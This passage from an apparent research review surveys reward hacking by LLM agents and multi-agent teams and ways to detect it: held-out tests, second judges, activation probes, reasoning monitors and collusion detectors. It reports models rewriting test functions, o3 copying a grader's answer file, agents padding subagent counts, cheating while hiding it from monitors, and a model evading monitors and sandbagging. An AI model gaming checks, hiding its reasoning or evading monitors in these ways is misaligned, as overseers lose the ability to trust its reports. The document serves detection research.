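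| Ten vague subtasks | 20% | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Ten trivial subtasks | 100% | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

With only the first term, starting ten subagents earns more reward than dividing the work usefully, even if most of them fail. Adding the second term corrects this for vague subtasks, but it also rewards trivial subtasks because they are easy to finish. In this example, the useful division earns the most only once both weights fall below 0.125.

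Reducing the weights might come too late if the orchestrator already has a strong habit of starting trivial subtasks. Kimi K2.5's training, like GRPO, compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If every attempt started ten trivial subtasks, the orchestrator would have to try a useful division again before it could learn from the difference.

The Kimi team also changed how it counts steps. It now counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage, instead of adding up every agent's steps. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 20 steps, the count is 21. Splitting the longest subtask into two halves of 10 steps reduces the count to 13, because the slowest subagent then needs 12. Kimi explains in its announcement of the model that extra subtasks help only if they shorten the longest path through the work.

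Zhang describes this measure as a credit signal for the orchestrator that penalises padding. By itself, the formula removes the benefit of padding but does not penalise it. If the orchestrator adds seven trivial subagents that take two steps each, the count stays at 21, while an ordinary total of steps would rise from 43 to 57. The new measure therefore discourages padding less than an ordinary total would.

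The report shows that the designers of a commercial system treated this kind of gaming as a real problem and changed the reward to prevent it. The team's account of the reward gives no frequency for the gaming and does not compare training with and without the second term. The team may have seen the behaviour in its own runs or only anticipated it. Zhang points out that the public material is not detailed enough for others to reproduce the training.

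The finished system seems to divide work usefully on some tasks. On a test of collecting many separate facts, the team scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. Results were more mixed in *SwarmBench* (2026), an independent comparison of models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 had the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Kimi K2.5 might still have been starting too many subagents, or it might have divided the work unevenly, leaving most of them waiting for the slowest.

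The Kimi team avoided dividing credit between agents by training only the orchestrator and keeping the subagents fixed, so the case provides no evidence about sharper credit between agents. The loophole came from an extra reward for an intermediate action, like the step marks in the earlier experiments. Fixed subagents cannot learn their part of a trick that needs two agents, but the orchestrator can still learn to exploit their existing behaviour.

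## Detection by checking the score against a second measure

The most direct way to detect evaluator overoptimisation is to score the same outputs with a second measure that the agents did not train on, and track the difference between the two scores during training. Reading transcripts is not always enough. In a small test in *BenchShield* (2026), a model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the official result missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

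The second measure for the planner and the coder could be unit tests that they never train on. Suppose the designers score 400 programs before training and another 400 after.

| | Judge's mark | Share of programs that pass | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| After training | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The judge was too generous from the start, so only the 0.15 growth in the gap is evidence of something the agents learned. Sampling error could also hide a real improvement. A pass rate of 0.50 on 400 programs has a standard error of 0.025, and the change between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.035. True performance could therefore have risen by 0.07 undetected, which would explain about half of the increase in the judge's score. With 50 programs each time, the standard error of the change would be 0.10, and an improvement as large as the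 whole increase could go undetected.

A growing gap does not prove gaming, because the coder might have learned to write clearer programs, which the judge rightly rewards and the tests don't measure. Designers can investigate by reading programs that fail the tests but get high marks from the judge.

### Independent errors and no selection

Any error that the two measures share does not show up in the gap between them. Suppose confident comments add 0.15 to the judge's average mark and 0.075 to a second judge's. The gap then grows by only 0.075, half the actual inflation in the first judge's marks. The second measure's errors therefore need to be independent of the first's. The strict evaluator that Hu and colleagues used did not fully meet this requirement, because it shared its test cases with the leaky one.

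The tests themselves can also be weak. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) wrote incorrect solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of 49 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models' pass rates were 14 percentage points higher on the weakly tested tasks than on robust tasks that people had rated equally difficult. A team can therefore look better on weak tests than it is, but the difference does not measure deliberate gaming, because weak tests also accept honest mistakes.

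The designers must also keep the second measure out of training and out of any choice between models. Suppose they save 20 versions of a team, all with a true pass rate of 0.50, test each on 200 fresh programs and keep the version with the best result. That result would be about 0.57 by chance alone. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls this effect an "overfitting tax". The more candidates a system ranks, the more likely the winner's score is to overstate its quality.

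Held-out checks can also leak. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) examined language models that search for better programs, with some configurations held out to test whether the programs generalised. Three of the 12 task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration. Removing the disclosure in a controlled test revealed failures to generalise. Prohibitions in the task description did not solve the problem. One description forbade built-in configuration values, but the winning program read the value while running and then switched to code for that value, which followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose.

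### Held-out tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked the accuracy of held-out tests against human review. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and test files that the agents could read and edit. For each problem, they held back 30% of the tests, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one.

On the 145 problems with clear specifications, the published percentages correspond to nine flagged programs. Two were clear hacks, three were rules of thumb that worked on many inputs without solving the problem, and four were honest attempts. The last four each failed only one held-out test. Requiring two failures would have removed these false alarms, but Gabor and colleagues kept the threshold at one because agents often mix a general solution with stored answers, and the resulting programs pass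 many of the held-out tests.

The tests also missed three of Claude Code's rules of thumb, which passed every test because the inputs were not varied enough. Some hacks failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out results could not reveal them. An AI judge that read the finished programs did better on the clear problems. It had one false alarm and no known misses for GPT-5, though the data contained only 12 examples of hacking.

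When a team of agents writes a program, held-out tests can show that the final program fails, but not whether the planner suggested the trick that inflated the score or the coder found it alone.

### Changed but equivalent problems

Researchers can also change a problem in ways that should not matter, instead of holding tests back. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, described sets of trains to language models and asked for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. A correct rule might be that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. The checker tested only whether an answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could also pass by listing each train's direction, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".

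Helff and colleagues then checked the same answer on a copy of the problem in which every train and car had a new name but kept its colour and other features. The red-car rule still works on the copy, but the list fails because the copy has no train 0. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original and failed on the copy.

| Model | Hardest 250 tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in all 1,000 tasks |
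|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 mini produced more correct rules and more shortcuts when it reasoned more. Helff and colleagues attribute shortcuts to reinforcement learning against automatic checkers, since none of the models without such training produced any. The comparison is imperfect because two Olmo 3 models with this training also produced no shortcuts, and Helff and colleagues could only presume how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

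A training experiment gives better evidence. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, each trained for about 500 steps, one against the original checker and the other against the renamed problems. For the copy trained on the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the score on the renamed problems levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. This offers only limited reassurance, because the renamed problems supplied that copy's training score and so could not serve as an independent check on it.

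False alarms should be rare, because a genuine rule doesn't depend on names, but Helff and colleagues report no separate audit. The method can miss shortcuts that don't use names. For example, a model could list the exact combination of colours and lengths of every eastbound train, and that list would still work after the renaming.

The check works unmodified on a team's final answer. It might also show which agent took the shortcut, but this use is untested. Researchers could give the coder the renamed problem and leave the planner's message unchanged. The message would still help if it stated the red-car rule, but not if it listed trains by name.

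### A second judge for open-ended work

Essays and medical advice have no exact check, so the second measure usually has to be another judge. *Rubric Dropout* graded the same set of unfamiliar questions every 20 training steps with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Their training judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question.

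At every checkpoint, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected, weighted by importance. If the judge newly credits 40 equally important criteria and all three panel members reject 20 of them, the share is 50%.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
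| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise under GPT-4o-mini could occur without gaming. Once a model stops improving, few of its newly credited criteria are real gains, so the judge's random mistakes account for a larger share. Results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, suggest that random mistakes don't explain the whole rise. The HealthBench score of the model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the model trained against GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to the end.

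Requiring all three panel members to agree limits false alarms but misses cases on which they disagree. This rule does not make the panel's errors independent of the training judge's. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake was crediting a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of its parts.

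The rubric is another shared source of error. Even with the better training judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that read the answers without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Replacing the judge but keeping the rubric would not have revealed this decline.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the judge's flaw themselves. Their training score was

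score = ordinary judge's mark + 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature

The rewarded feature might be self-praise, certain words or a particular format. Subtracting the ordinary mark from the score with the bonus leaves exactly half the share of answers with the feature, so the researchers could see when gaming began. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of task and feature, starting between steps 68 and 478. The subtraction is useful for experiments, but it cannot reveal flaws in the ordinary judge, because that judge's mark is part of both scores.

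A second measure can also miss gaming if it favours the same kinds of answers as the training score. One model learned to praise its own answers. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, it scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, it scored 10.5 to the other model's 8.5, so a designer who relied on Arena-Hard alone would have picked the gamed model. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that gamed answers can match the Arena-Hard judge's preferences.

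They also built a detector for designers who have no clean score, an AI agent that reads the training log, compares early answers with late ones, proposes a habit the model may have learned and searches for the step at which the habit took hold. It found the start of gaming in all six runs. The more accurate of its two versions was off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in one run where the starting point was uncertain, between steps 301 and 443. Monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six. All six runs contained gaming, so the test didn't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm on runs without gaming.

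In a team, a second judge of the final report would have the same limitation as held-out tests. A log detector could catch more if it compared each agent's early messages with its later ones, because a planner's new habit might be obvious in its plans even when the final program looks sound.

### Correct answers obtained by cheating

A second score can miss gaming when the output is correct. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), an agent had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. The identifiers were correct, so the grader's hidden recalculation accepted them.

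Thaman therefore scored every run twice. A grader outside the agent's reach recalculated the expected results on hidden data, and a set of rules searched the record of commands and file access for exploits. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, also combines both kinds of evidence by giving AI judges a record of the agent's file access, its final program, and its scores on public and held-out data.

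The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers data processing, log analysis, speeding up programs and reconstructing files. Thaman tested 13 models and found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9%. The comparison most relevant to training is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, had an exploit rate of 0.6% (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training used reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Their entire later training differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The paper lists only 40 task instances per model, too few to yield a rate of 0.6%, so the percentages presumably count individual steps.

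Thaman read 50 flagged runs and found three false alarms, all from agents that had listed a directory without using what they saw. He found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs, but exploits are rare, so this sample is too small to show that the rules miss few of them. Finding none in 50 is compatible with a rate of nearly 6% among unflagged runs. If the rules flagged 65 of 1,000 runs, about 61 would be real exploits, and the 935 unflagged runs could contain as many as 54 more.

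Changing the environment removed most of the exploits.

| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5% |
| File names or intermediate values vary between runs | 5.2% |
| Grader verifies each step | 4.4% |
| Agents can read fewer files | 4.1% |
| Grader isolated and strict about formats | 3.8% |
| All four changes | 0.8% |

The rate of successful runs fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the changes did not make honest work noticeably harder. The low exploit rate may not last on more difficult work. On harder versions of the standard tasks, exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including two Claude models that had shown no exploits before.

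Thaman tested only single agents, but some of his tasks formed chains in which each step needed files from the one before. The grader recalculated those intermediate files and rejected fabricated ones. A team could use the same check whenever one agent hands work to another, and it would show which agent supplied a fabricated file. The check would not help with a plan written to impress the judge, because a plan has no correct value to recalculate.

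### Predicting the first loophole

The checks described so far detect gaming after it has started. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict it before training. They studied AI judges that check a model's answers to mathematics problems against the known answers. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

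A model can learn a trick only if it produces the trick and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the expected number of rewarded uses per training step the trick's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that use the trick × share of uses the judge accepts

They trained on 256 answers per step. The figures in this example are invented.

| Trick | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure |
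|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of correctness | 4% | 60% | 6.1 |
| Lone brace | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |
| "Thought process:" | 1.2% | 20% | 0.6 |

The model is likely to learn the claim before the brace, because it would earn a reward for the claim about nine times as often. Auditing only the judge would make the brace look like the biggest risk.

Models exploited a trick in 12 of 36 training runs with seven judges. In all 12, the first trick exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That trick had the highest acceptance rate in only six of the 12 runs and was the model's most frequent trick in only two. In four further runs, the training program automatically rejected one known trick, as a designer might after finding it. The predictions of the next trick were correct in three of these four runs.

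Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure could also warn that a run was at risk. They took the lowest exposure that had led to gaming with four of the judges, 1.92, and used it as the warning threshold for nine runs with the other three. The threshold classified eight runs correctly and gave one false alarm.

All the gaming happened on hard problems, where GRPO gives an accepted attempt a larger advantage because the judge accepts few others. In a group of eight, the advantage is about 1.9 if the judge accepts a fifth of the attempts and about 0.7 if it accepts nearly two-thirds. Lyu and colleagues cite a related result from CATCH, a 2026 testbed that builds loopholes into programming tasks. In CATCH, the model's initial tendency to cheat and the difficulty of earning reward also affected when gaming emerged.

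The main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers had to plant the tricks. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model used a trick in only 19 of 174,760 answers, far too rarely for training to pick up within 300 steps, so they first fine-tuned it on examples in which about a quarter of the answers were tricks. In six more runs they planted only two tricks, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again predicted which one would win every time. Small amounts of cheating in training data are realistic, and Lyu and colleagues found that about 1% was enough for the behaviour to return during reinforcement learning in *Countdown-Code*, a test environment that separates passing the tests from solving the problem. An audit of known tricks also can't predict one that nobody has listed.

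For a trick that needs two agents, the exposure would depend on how often each agent does its part. If 5% of plans include a request for a confident comment, the coder adds one half the time and the judge accepts 60% of the results, the exposure is 256 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 3.8. Extending the calculation to two agents assumes that a team learns a joint trick as fast as one agent learns its own, which nobody has tested.

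Researchers could also use this method to test the March 2026 warning. In the main runs, tricks were rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they counted as exploited. If sharper credit speeds up gaming, a team trained with it should reach that point after fewer rewards than a team trained with a shared reward, given the same judge and initial exposure.

### Checking each agent's credit

A team's final output can look sound even though one agent has learned to game its own credit. Suppose the judge underrates compact code by 0.2 and overrates programs with confident comments by 0.2. If the coder writes correct, compact code and the planner asks for a confident comment, the two errors cancel. The judge's mark and the share of tests passed might then both be 0.80, leaving no over-reward gap.

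The designers would calculate each agent's counterfactual credit for the same messages twice, once from the judge's marks and once from the tests. The difference between the two results would reveal the problem.

| Message | Credit from the judge | Credit from the tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that asks for a confident comment | +0.20 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Compact program that handles the edge cases | +0.10 | +0.30 | −0.20 |

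The difference estimates the part of each credit that comes from the judge's error. Here the planner gets too much credit and the coder too little.

No published study appears to have tried this check, so its usefulness is an inference from how the credit works. Chen and colleagues compared C3's credit with a reference from separate reruns, but both used the same kind of score, so the comparison measured sampling error and not the evaluator's mistakes. The check should add little extra work, because the second evaluator only has to score outputs that the methods already produce. C3 produces a finished output for every rerun, and the method from Li and colleagues produces an answer with and without the Thinker.

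Noise would make the check unreliable for single messages. Suppose the over-reward gap varies between reruns of the same plan with a standard deviation of 0.4. With four plans and four reruns of each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.23 by C3's formula, which is larger than the 0.20 in the table. Averaging the difference over 50 requests reduces the standard error to about 0.03, which is small enough to identify a habit.

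Averaging the credits over all plans reveals nothing, however, because C3 compares each plan with others from the same planner, so the credits for one request always add up to zero. The designers would have to group plans by a feature, such as whether they call for a comment, and average within each group. Even this fails once every plan calls for a comment, because there are no plans without that feature to compare with. The designers could then use plans from the untrained planner as the alternatives. Park made a similar swap to look for free-riding, but recorded only the change in the judge's mark. Running the tests on the same programs would have shown whether each agent's training had improved the work or only the mark.

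Per-agent grades need a slightly different comparison, since a judge gives them without estimating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Counterfactual credit from the tests would be a better check than a second judge grading the same messages, which might reward the same wording. If a planner's grades rise over training while its plans make no more difference to the test results than before, the planner is probably learning to exploit its judge.

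Designers who find such a planner will want to correct the problem, for example by removing the suspicious messages from training. The tests then influence what the agents learn, and the agents that remain will be those whose tricks also pass the tests. To tell whether the correction worked, designers would need a separate set of tests that they did not use to make it.

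## Detection from transcripts, reasoning, model internals and credit statistics

For some jobs, designers have no second score they trust, but they can still look for gaming in what the agents write, in the models' internals, and in the credit that training already calculates. None of this evidence measures the quality of the work, so a detector can do well in a test by picking up something that just happened to occur alongside gaming in that test.

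### Reading the agents' reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A reasoning monitor is usually another model that reads this text and flags signs of cheating. It can detect only cheating that shows in the text, and one model in the Meta experiments on copying never acknowledged its tricks.

Penalising flagged runs during training can make this worse, because a model can avoid the penalty by still using the trick but no longer explaining it. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, a flag subtracts 1 point, and a model makes four attempts at a hard problem.

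| Attempt | Tests | Flag | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Honest, fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheats and explains the trick | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheats after bland reasoning | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 |

Training reinforces only the silent cheat. If one of the honest attempts had passed, it would have earned the same reward, so the danger is greatest on problems the model can rarely solve. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies for the general point that monitoring reasoning is fragile under optimisation pressure.

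Keeping the flags out of the reward removes the direct pressure, but discarding every flagged model would still favour those that cheat silently.

Reasoning has also become less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as how far a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports from the same card that the decline was "substantial" and held across most output lengths.

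Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks, though OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. The overview gives no cause for the decline, so the case is not evidence that penalties produced it.

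OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It regards Astra as better aligned, which may well be right. But the number of flags alone cannot establish this, because it would also halve if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's. The detection rate should fall by less than that if the monitor also reads the model's actions.

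Agents in a team can also split a trick between them so that no single agent's text looks suspicious. For example, a planner might ask for a short summary of what the code handles, and the coder might write a reassuring one. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes earlier work in which an attack split between several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time. The defence worked only if the defender knew which copies belonged together. Designers who train a team know which agents belong to it, so their monitor should check the whole run.

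### A direction for shortcuts

Another option is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output. Wu and Tang (2026) did this in *From Rebound to Remedy* while two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, learned to cheat on programming problems. Both models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

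The models cheated early in training, mostly stopped, and then started again. In roughly the first 10 training steps, they rewrote the tests in many attempts but kept real checks, which their own programs then failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly and rarely succeeded. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. Both models showed this pattern across five random seeds. A designer who inspected a run at step 20 could easily have concluded that the cheating had stopped for good.

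The models seem to have returned to cheating when they earned too little reward from solving problems honestly. Phi kept solving the easier problems and never returned to cheating, whereas Llama solved fewer of them and did return. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct attempts could count towards each update, and lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made successful cheating start sooner in both models.

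To look for a matching signal in the activations, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker was taking a shortcut. In one pair, a worker whose bonus metric counts closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. From 60 of these pairs they calculated

direction = average of (activations for the shortcut sentence − activations for the honest sentence)

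An attempt's shortcut score is the dot product of its activations and this direction. The score is high when the activations resemble those for the shortcut sentences. The direction sorted all 20 remaining pairs correctly, and it hardly changed when Wu and Tang recalculated it from the trained models.

The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The shortcut score separated cheating attempts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97, while control directions for wordiness, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating much less closely than the shortcut score did.

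These cheats were easy to find without looking inside the model, since a text search for a rewritten test function would find them. The experiment does not cover cheats that look like ordinary work, which are harder to detect. The controls also do not establish whether the score responds to shortcut-taking in general or to something about programs that contain their own tests.

### Training against the shortcut score

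Wu and Tang then used the score to reduce the reward of suspicious attempts. They measured how far each attempt's shortcut score lay above the average for its group, in standard deviations, and called this *z*. In the more successful of two versions, an attempt with *z* above zero received

new reward = reward × (1 − α × s(*z*)), where s(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A successful cheat earns 3.5 before the penalty. At *z* = 1, s(*z*) is 0.73, so the cheat still earns about 0.9 when α is 1, more than the 0.5 an honest program gets for compiling but failing the tests. When α is 2, the cheat earns −1.6. This probably explains why Phi's cheating rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2.

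The table compares this penalty with the alternatives after training in which the models could rewrite the tests. Wu and Tang measured cheating while the models could still rewrite the tests, and locked the tests to measure problems solved.

| Method | Phi: cheated | Phi: solved | Llama: cheated | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
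| Fixed deduction for each unit of *z* | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward multiplied as above, α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The AI judge, a small Claude model asked a general question about whether an attempt exploited the evaluator, achieved most of the reduction without access to activations. The results have no error bars, so the lead of 7 to 9 percentage points over the judge is uncertain. The multiplied reward also reduced cheating in two Qwen3 models, from 79.0% to 18.1% in one and from 75.2% to 16.0% in the other.

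At α = 2, the formula cancels the reward of any attempt whose score is even slightly above average, including honest, correct programs. This did little damage in practice. When Phi trained with the tests locked, it solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it.

Wu and Tang describe reading the activations at the last token of the prompt, but every attempt in a group has the same prompt, so the scores would be identical and the penalty would never apply. They presumably read the activations somewhere in the answer.

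The penalty can also encourage the model to hide its cheating, as penalties on written reasoning can. Wu and Tang deliberately gave no bonus for low shortcut scores, so that the model would not learn to suppress them. GRPO restores that incentive because it compares attempts within a group. Suppose all four attempts in a group cheat, two with *z* = +1 and two with *z* = −1. Their rewards become −1.6 for the first two and 3.5 for the others, so training reinforces the cheats with lower detector scores. Wu and Tang do not report how well the shortcut score identifies the cheating that remains after this training.

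### Detectors of collusion

A loophole that takes two agents to exploit poses a further detection problem, because the evidence may lie in how the agents act together. The most closely related research is on secret collusion, in which some agents covertly steer a group towards an outcome its operator has not approved. Collusion detectors often use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations.

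Rose and colleagues trained probes on simulated committee discussions, applied a probe to each agent and combined the scores. Combining them is difficult because nobody knows in advance which agents are colluding. Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, and ten agents can form 1,013. One method looks for the most suspicious group, and another averages over all possible groups. No method did best on every task.

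On a new task in which agents playing blackjack secretly shared information about the cards through public signals, the best probe method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. The probes transferred only partly to environments where collusion had emerged without an instruction. In one of these, agents mentioned the coordination in just 2 of 229 colluding runs, so a transcript monitor would have had almost no explicit evidence of it.

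The high scores turned out to reflect the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself. In the benchmark that Rose and colleagues built, every colluder had received this instruction and no honest agent had. When Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it, the published probe could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's version of another detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

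They then trained a new probe with refusers among its negative examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but mostly by relying on the instruction and the note of refusal in the model's input. When they removed both passages, its AUROC fell to 0.61.

The timing of a test can also inflate a detector's results. In these simulations, a committee discusses a case for four rounds and then votes. A rule that only checked the votes reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. The results of Park's text classifier, which did best on a single agent, may be similarly inflated.

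For a fairer test, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same prompt and let each decide whether to join. A probe trained on those decisions reached an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the activations carry some information about the choice itself. The table shows the share of collusion attempts that each of three detectors caught before the vote, with thresholds set to give false alarms in 1% of runs without collusion. The last column assumes 10,000 runs, of which 100 involve collusion.

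| Detector | Attempts caught | Real cases among all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that mostly detects the instruction | 93% | 93 of 192 |
| Probe for the decision | 45% | 45 of 144 |
| Reader of every agent's public position | 5% | 5 of 104 |

The public reader did badly because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the group's secret aim before the vote. A threshold set to give 1% false alarms on one wording of the prompts no longer guaranteed that rate on another. Mohsin and Rahman also describe a study in which colluders learned that a probe was monitoring them. The probe still ranked agents about as well as before, but it caught fewer colluders at a fixed threshold.

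Agents that learn a loophole in training are not told to collude, so the most relevant test is one in which Mohsin and Rahman trained the secret goal into the models' weights. No prompt mentioned collusion, yet the probes reached an AUROC of 0.995, even on messages written before any colluder had argued for the goal in public. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that this score may partly reflect other traces of the extra training. Such traces would not identify the cheating agents in a team trained by reinforcement learning, because training changes every agent.

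Neither benchmark includes agents that learn to exploit a flawed evaluator, and such agents may not resemble secret colluders. For example, a planner can openly ask for a checklist and a coder can tick off every item. Both are cooperating, as their designers wanted. A probe for secret coordination might find nothing, because neither agent needs to hide anything from the other or represent the behaviour as an exploit.

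### Influence and variation in credit

The first version of the C3 paper proposed two warning signs based on credit. Its impact statement, which also warned about sharper credit, advised designers to review a team when one agent's influence on another is unusually high or when credit hardly varies among alternative messages. Designers can check for both signs using the reruns that C3 already makes.

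Chen and colleagues define influence as the mutual information between the choice of message and the teammate's reply:

I(J; Y | h) = H(Y | h) − H(Y | J, h)

J is the alternative that the program inserts, Y is the teammate's next message, and h is everything the agent could read when it wrote the alternative. H is entropy, which measures unpredictability. Influence is therefore how much more predictable the teammate's message becomes once we know which alternative it answers.

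Suppose two plans are equally likely, and the coder writes either program A or program B. If plan 1 always leads to A and plan 2 always leads to B, influence is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the coder's choice doesn't depend on the plan, influence is zero. If each plan leads to its own program 80% of the time, influence is 0.19 nats.

Designers already look for very low influence, which is a fault because it means an agent is ignoring its teammate. Very high influence could mean that one agent has learned to steer another with a particular phrase, such as a request for a checklist that reliably produces ticks. But it could equally mean that the coder has learned to follow good plans.

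A designer who treated a rise in influence as a warning would have flagged C3, even though it was working as intended. Influence was 0.187 nats with the full method and 0.149 without the step that subtracts the average score of the other alternatives. In the example with two plans, that is like a coder following the plan 80% of the time instead of 77%.

The estimate also depends on how replies are encoded. Chen and colleagues cut each reply to 256 characters, convert it to a short code, keep the 64 most common codes and put all other replies in one category. Replies that differ by one word get different codes. If a coder's programs are long and varied, most will fall into the leftover category, and influence will look low even if the coder follows every plan closely.

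Small samples, by contrast, bias the estimate upward. For a simpler estimate that uses only whether the team passed or failed, the revised paper gives this bias as roughly (*n* − 1) / (2*nc*) for *n* alternatives with *c* reruns each. With four alternatives and four reruns of each, the bias is about 0.09 nats, so a message that nobody reads would appear to have some influence.

Low variation in credit is just as ambiguous. Success lowers it, because alternatives that all solve a problem get the same score and therefore zero credit. The alternatives scored the same in four of the 12 cases reviewed in the first version. In one of those four, the team had to convert a point to polar coordinates, and all the alternatives were correct.

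Noise can also hide a real lack of variation. In the revised paper, the variance of credit at the first decision was 0.092 in a chain of three agents and 0.093 in a chain of ten, but the ten-agent figure was almost entirely noise. An alarm for low variance would not have distinguished the two chains.

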